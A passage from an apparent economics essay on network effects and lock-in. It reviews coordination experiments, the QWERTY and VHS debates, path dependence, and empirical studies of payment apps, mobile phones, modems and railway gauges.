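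Nobody in these groups personally preferred one name to the other, so a person who knew the whole group's choices would have switched only when half of the others had. A quarter was probably enough because people relied on a few recent partners. Someone who happens to meet several members of the minority in a row may switch, which makes the next person more likely to switch too. The critical share would be different if people had other tastes, payoffs or memories.

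James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler introduced tastes in a 2021 experiment. Group members began by preferring one action, and their preferences then moved gradually towards the other. Anyone who switched actions early paid a penalty for failing to match the others. A threshold model in the tradition of Granovetter correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a group would abandon its old norm.

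Many groups kept a norm that had become harmful to them, even when the members set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups changed when measures helped everybody understand the gains from changing. *The Quest for QWERTY* probably had a different result because its players could all read in the same table that one platform was better for everyone. When preferences change gradually and privately, each person may want to move without knowing that the others do too.

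### What small groups and short sessions cannot test

Convergence in a group of four is weak evidence that a town would converge. Suppose two of the four like A and two like B, and each responds to the balance among the other three. If one B-lover tries A, the other sees three people on A and follows whenever J is above b, which ends the split. In a large population with J = 1.5b, a third of the people would have to switch by mistake at the same time to end it. A herd of four is just as fragile, because one B-lover who leaves will bring the other along if J is below 3b.

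Conversely, an outcome may look permanent only because the experiment stops. The herd in the earlier town of 20 took about sixty rounds on average to break, but most of these experiments had fifteen rounds in a set. Lim and Neary's 200 rounds were enough to show a group of 20 moving between outcomes, but no session could show how rarely a group of 1,000 would do so.

No number of sessions can establish that an outcome has probability one. If sixty independent markets all chose the better platform, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. Hossain and Morgan's sixty markets were not fully independent, because the same 80 people formed new groups in each set. For the well-connected minority's 24 wins, the corresponding upper limit is about 12 per cent.

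The largest gap in the experiments concerns whether people benefit from the number of users who choose the same product or from the share who do, since the certainty of lock-in depends on this difference. The two are hard to tell apart in a group of fixed size. If 20 people will choose in total, paying 1 point for each match is the same as paying 19 points multiplied by the share of others who match. The theories disagree about what happens as the number of users grows without limit. An experimenter could begin to test this by letting newcomers join the same market for thousands of choices, and paying some groups by the number of matching users and others by their share.

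## What markets show

Experimenters can run the same market sixty times, but a real market runs only once. Suppose everyone in a country uses app A. The chance of this outcome was 100 per cent if A was bound to win, and 50 per cent under Arthur's model with equal numbers of people preferring each app. Seeing A win therefore only doubles the odds that it was bound to win.

Comparing many districts or workplaces gives more observations but brings another problem. People who live or work together tend to have similar tastes, pay the same prices and see the same advertisements. Suppose nobody cares how many others use a new app (J = 0), and that 60 per cent of residents in a young district but only 20 per cent in an old one like it enough to install it. In the young district, 60 per cent of a resident's neighbours use the app, and she has a 60 per cent chance of using it herself. In the old district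 both figures are 20 per cent. A researcher who plots people's choices against their neighbours' choices gets a line with a slope of one, which looks like a very strong network effect.

The growth of adoption over time is just as ambiguous. If an app's price falls steadily and tastes follow a bell curve, adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Complementarity can produce the same S-shaped curve, and so can news of the app spreading by word of mouth.

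Dosi, Moneta and Stepanova (2019), in *Dynamic Increasing Returns and Innovation Diffusion*, set out to fit Pólya urn processes to data on how innovations spread. Such a fit needs a lot of data. In the town with evenly spread tastes, J = 0.9b leads to an even split and J = 1.1b to a herd. But when A has 60 per cent of users, the next newcomer chooses A with probability 59 per cent if J = 0.9b and 61 per cent if J = 1.1b. Telling the two cases apart takes about 2,400 newcomers, and A's share would have to stay near 60 per cent throughout, with no change in either app's quality or price.

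### The typewriter keyboard

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Its designers chose the layout partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming. According to David, QWERTY then won because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. August Dvorak's rival layout of the 1930s gained only a small following, although experiments seemed to show that it was much faster. David repeated a claim that typists who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

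Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this evidence in 1990. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they trace most of the claims for the Dvorak layout to Dvorak's own writings. Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, supervised the Navy study often cited in the layout's favour, which they call "transparently rigged". The ergonomic studies they prefer put the layout's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. They add that if the advantage were large, firms with many typists would have switched without waiting for anyone else.

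In a survey of the dispute, Douglas Puffert cites a higher figure of about 10 per cent, from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. If a typist types for four hours a day and retraining takes 160 hours, a 4 per cent gain in speed saves her about 9 minutes a day, so she needs about four years to recover the retraining time. A 10 per cent gain shortens that to just under two years. Both are far longer than ten days. Puffert accepts the critics' conclusion that switching would cost more than it gained.

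Beginners have to learn some layout anyway, so even a 2 per cent advantage is worth having for them. The main reason to learn QWERTY is that other people's keyboards use it. Coordination on the worse layout therefore probably causes a small loss.

The critics have not answered David's account of how QWERTY first won. They argued that rival layouts need not have suffered from a lack of schools, because manufacturers could have trained typists themselves. Puffert points out that they gave no evidence of manufacturers doing so in the years when QWERTY took over. Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that typists on other keyboards won some typing contests, but this doesn't settle the matter, because David had used one contest mainly to explain why touch typing caught on.

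### Three degrees of path dependence

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a market failure. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people fail to reach a better outcome even though a feasible arrangement, with benefits exceeding its costs, would have achieved it. They accept that the first two are common but count only the third as a market failure, and they know of no proven case of it in private markets.

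They argue that such cases should be rare because a product's owner can profit by ending them, and illustrate this with an example from Arthur. Product A is worth 10 to its first buyer and 0.1 more to each successive buyer. Product B is worth 4 to its first buyer and 0.3 more to each successive buyer. Left to themselves, all buyers choose A.

Suppose B has an owner, while A sells at cost. The owner has to give the first twenty buyers discounts worth 63 in total. After that, B is the better product even at full price, and the owner can charge the next eighty buyers up to 948 in total. The owner recovers the discounts if B ends up with more than 41 buyers.

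The owner would need to know in advance that B improves three times as fast as A. Puffert replies that people in the actual cases did not know such things. Kenneth Arrow, in his foreword to Arthur's collected articles, similarly tied the model to situations in which people form expectations from limited information. By Liebowitz and Margolis's definitions, this lack of knowledge makes the cases second-degree, a category they don't regard as a challenge to standard economics. Puffert still finds the cases interesting because the order of events can determine which firms profit and how well the economy works.

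The definition also makes third-degree cases hard to find. Whenever a worse product survives, an economist can infer that replacing it would have cost more than it was worth. Britain's small coal wagons, which lasted until the mid-twentieth century, are a useful test. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned a social return of about 24 per cent. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, the law made railways carry them or pay high compensation, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The switch to larger wagons came only after the government had nationalised the coal industry and the railways.

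Liebowitz and Margolis had cited Van Vleck's defense of the small wagons as suited to small deliveries. Scott later found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries. His figures make this the strongest case of costly lock-in in Puffert's survey, but it may not be third-degree, because Scott did not estimate what changing the law would have cost.

### Video recorders

The critics have the stronger case on the VHS video format, which people often cite as another inferior product that won. Sony's Betamax lost despite a two-year head start, but the two formats performed almost identically. In four tests by *Consumer Reports*, VHS had the better picture twice and Betamax once, with one tie. The main difference was that the VHS cassette was larger and held more tape. The first Betamax tapes recorded for one hour, too short for a film or a football game. Sony slowed the tape to record for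 two hours, its rivals slowed VHS to record for four, and the American company RCA chose VHS.

Complementarity can be at work even when the better product wins. Puffert describes a history by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because others were doing so and they expected it to become the standard. Arthur had suggested that video rental shops drove the process by stocking more films in the leading format. Cusumano and colleagues confirmed that shops did this, but only after VHS was well ahead, so rental explains why Sony eventually gave up on Betamax but not why VHS took the lead.

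VHS probably gained its lead because it offered longer recording time, and that lead became a monopoly because buyers' choices depended on what others chose. Neither the random order in which adopters arrive in Arthur's model nor quality alone explains the whole history.

### Measuring the pull of other users

The best estimates of how much people value a product's other users come from cases where their spending reveals that value, or where an outside event changes the number of users.

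Björkegren (2019), in *The Adoption of Network Goods*, estimated network effects from spending on calls, using records of nearly all mobile phone subscribers in Rwanda over four and a half years. Subscribers paid for each call, so they made only calls they valued at more than the price. He could therefore estimate what a friend's phone was worth to a subscriber from the calls she went on to make to that friend. He didn't have to infer the network effect from friends buying phones at similar times, which they might have done only because they had similar tastes.

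*Competition in Network Industries* simulates the effects of a second phone company entering Rwanda's market earlier. Prices could have been lower and investment in rural towers higher, for a welfare gain equal to about 1 per cent of GDP. Rwanda required the companies to connect calls to each other's customers, so a second company did not make it harder to reach anyone.

In Mexico, a government programme gave debit cards to a million poor households between 2009 and 2012, and small shops responded by installing card terminals. Higgins (2024), in *Financial Technology Adoption*, found that the number of other consumers with cards then rose by 21 per cent, and that richer consumers moved 13 per cent of their supermarket spending to small shops. These consumers had received nothing from the programme, so they probably changed their behaviour because more shops now took cards, which is an indirect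 network effect.

On 8 November 2016 the Indian government cancelled notes that made up 86.4 per cent of the value of the country's currency, according to the online appendix to a study of the event. *Shocks and Technology Adoption* (Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, 2023) uses data from a large provider of electronic wallets to compare districts that the cash shortage hit to different degrees. The shortage was temporary, but the increase in the use of wallets persisted.

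Persistence alone is weak evidence of complementarity, because a shopkeeper who has learned to use a wallet may keep it after cash returns, even if nobody else does. Crouzet and colleagues also found spillovers between neighbouring firms, which are stronger evidence. They estimate that adoption would have been 45 per cent lower without complementarities, but that figure depends on their model, in which all firms are alike and get the chance to adopt at random moments.

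### A payment app in Costa Rica

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption*, fitted a mean field game to the adoption of SINPE Móvil, an app for sending money between mobile phones that Costa Rica's central bank launched in 2015. By 2021 more than 60 per cent of adults used it. The researchers could link every transfer, and the date each user joined, to official records of people's relatives, neighbours and co-workers. About three quarters of transfers were between people connected in one of these ways.

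In their model, a person chooses when to pay a one-off cost to join. Her yearly benefit is

x(θ₀ + θₙN)

where N is the share of people who have joined and x is her own liking for the app, which drifts at random. (The two thetas here are constants, the same for everybody.) If joining costs enough, there are three stationary outcomes. Nobody uses the app in one, and the other two have low and high adoption. The one with low adoption is unstable, like the tipping points in the one-shot game. Even with everyone looking ahead, adoption is gradual, because people wait for others to join and for their own liking to rise.

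To separate complementarity from shared tastes, the study followed workers who moved to new firms after losing their jobs in mass layoffs, in which firms of at least 50 people cut their workforce by at least 30 per cent. Among workers who did not yet use the app, moving to a firm where the share of users was 10 percentage points higher raised the chance of joining by about 3.5 points. Among 1,554 workers who already used it, the same difference raised the number of transfers by about 10 per cent.

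The estimate for existing users is more convincing because they already knew about the app, whereas new users may just have heard of it from their new colleagues. Adding controls for date and other factors cut the estimate for existing users by more than half, which means much of the raw association had other causes. Workers also choose their new firms, and the researchers can allow for this only by comparing people with similar histories.

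Alvarez, Argente and colleagues set θₙ at twice θ₀, based on separate comparisons of neighbourhoods, so a person gets three times as much from the app when everyone uses it as when nobody else does. Their model predicts that 93 per cent of people in a typical neighbourhood will eventually join. According to Douglas Araujo, more than 80 per cent of Costa Ricans over 15 were active users by 2025, which is consistent with the prediction so far. A revised version of the paper (2026) again reports sizeable complementarities.

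High adoption may not have been a certainty. In the calibrated model, joining costs 8.5 times the yearly benefit that the keenest possible user would get if nobody else ever joined. If her liking for the app stayed at its maximum, the app would be worth 12.9 times that benefit to her, after discounting the future and allowing for the chance that she stops using it. But her liking can only fall from there, and the model's random drift lowers the value to about 8.6, slightly more than the cost of joining. She therefore joins even if she expects to be alone, and others follow.

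If the cost had been 2 per cent higher, nobody joining would also have been an equilibrium. We don't know the model's parameters that precisely, so we can't tell whether success was certain or only possible.

El Salvador's government gave $30 in bitcoin to everyone who downloaded its payment app, Chivo Wallet. Within seven months 70 per cent of people knew about the app, but few used it. Alvarez and colleagues suggest that the bonus was too small to rule out an equilibrium in which nobody uses the app.

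In *Drivers of Digital Payment Adoption* (2025), Argente, Gonzalez Alvarez and colleagues compare Costa Rica's SINPE Móvil with Brazil's Pix and Mexico's CoDi. SINPE Móvil and Pix reached nearly all income groups within five years, while CoDi has few users, most of them with high incomes. The researchers attribute the success of SINPE Móvil and Pix to low costs, strong network effects, coordination among providers and early publicity. Three countries are too few to show which of these mattered most.

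### The spread of tastes in real markets

Private taste is usually hard to observe, but in payments, age is a fair proxy. Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics and Technology Diffusion*, found that younger adults in India are far more likely to use mobile payments, and that shops with younger customers have more reason to accept them. Young people may also live where business is growing for other reasons, so the researchers used historical birth rates to isolate the effect of age. They conclude that too few businesses adopt and that the young bear most of the loss, much as people who prefer B do in a town that has settled on A.

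Tastes can also differ because firms gain by differing from their rivals. In 1997 modem makers introduced two incompatible standards for 56K modems, which connected homes to the internet by telephone. Many in the industry expected one standard to win. Angelique Augereau, Shane Greenstein and Marc Rysman reported in 2006 that internet providers were less likely to choose a standard the more of their local competitors had chosen it. Modem owners wanted a provider that used the same standard as their modem, so a provider that picked a different standard from its rivals could serve customers they could not. The market stayed split until an international body issued a common standard in 1998.

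Kikuchi looked for complementarity in the adoption of SWIFT gpi, a faster system for international payments, by 17 of the world's largest banks. Banks more central in the network adopted earlier (a correlation of −0.69 between centrality and adoption date). This would also happen if the system were worth more to banks that handle more payments, and 17 banks are too few to rule out that explanation.

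### Using several products at once

Many people keep two apps instead of choosing one. Suppose a town has herded on A, and a person can add B at a cost of k while keeping A. She can use B with the share q of her contacts who also have it. If her taste is −b, adding B gains her

2bq − k

J does not appear in this formula because she loses no contacts by adding B. If a fifth of her contacts have B and b = 1, she keeps both apps as long as k is below 0.4, whether J is 2 or 200.

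B still needs a minimum number of users, since q has to exceed k/(2b). When a second account takes almost no effort, one or two contacts are enough, as Quelle and colleagues found among academics joining Bluesky. But the B-lovers can't drop A, because the A-lovers have no reason to install B. Everyone in the town has A and a minority also has B, so someone who counted only A's users would see a complete herd.

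Some products are much harder than others to adopt alongside a rival. A video recorder cost about $1,000 when RCA launched its VHS machine, so few households had a reason to buy a recorder in each format. A typist needs weeks to learn a second keyboard layout. A payment app is easy to add, and its users can still pay with cash. Araujo reports that greater use of SINPE Móvil was associated with lower cash withdrawals, so the app appears to have replaced some cash but not all.

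### Complete herds, survivors and lasting splits

| Market | Outcome | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home video recorders | VHS alone | similar tastes, costly to own both, and Sony withdrew |
| Railway gauge in North America | one standard after six | long-distance traffic made matching valuable |
| Keyboards | QWERTY, with a few Dvorak users | small differences in quality, costly to learn both |
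| Personal computers in the 1990s | Windows, with Macintosh survivors | graphics professionals had a strong taste for the Macintosh |
| Payments in Costa Rica | most adults use SINPE Móvil, and cash remains | cheap to use both |
| Home and broadcast video | VHS at home, a Beta format in broadcasting | the groups rarely exchanged tapes |
| 56K modems | split until a common standard | providers gained by differing from rivals |
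| Railway gauges worldwide | split by region | each line matched its neighbours |

Complete herds are rarer than Arthur's model suggests. In home video, the seller completed the herd by withdrawing Betamax. Buyers alone might have left it with a small market share, as people with strong tastes do in the logistic town. But a seller with few customers may not cover its costs, and when it withdraws, even its most loyal customers have to switch.

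The Macintosh survived because some users wanted it much more than others did. Liebowitz and Margolis note that graphics professionals chose it early, when it was expensive and nothing comparable ran on the dominant system. They correspond to the stubborn people in threshold models. Broadcasters kept a Beta format because they valued its editing advantages and lost little by differing from home users. They rarely shared tapes with home users, which made them a cohesive group in Morris's theory.

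Railways have stayed split the longest. George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches from a mining tramway near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railways now use it. Engineers have mostly preferred wider gauges, but new lines nearly always copied the lines they connected to. A railway benefits more from matching its neighbours than from matching the most common gauge worldwide, so regions that started with different gauges grew until they met, like the two halves of the divided grid in Morris's theory.

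North America moved to one standard railway gauge once long-distance traffic made the breaks between gauges costly. Australia and Argentina still have three regional gauges each. Spain's gauge differs from France's, and trade with the rest of Europe has made the difference more expensive every year, but the estimated $5 billion cost of converting it has so far prevented a change.
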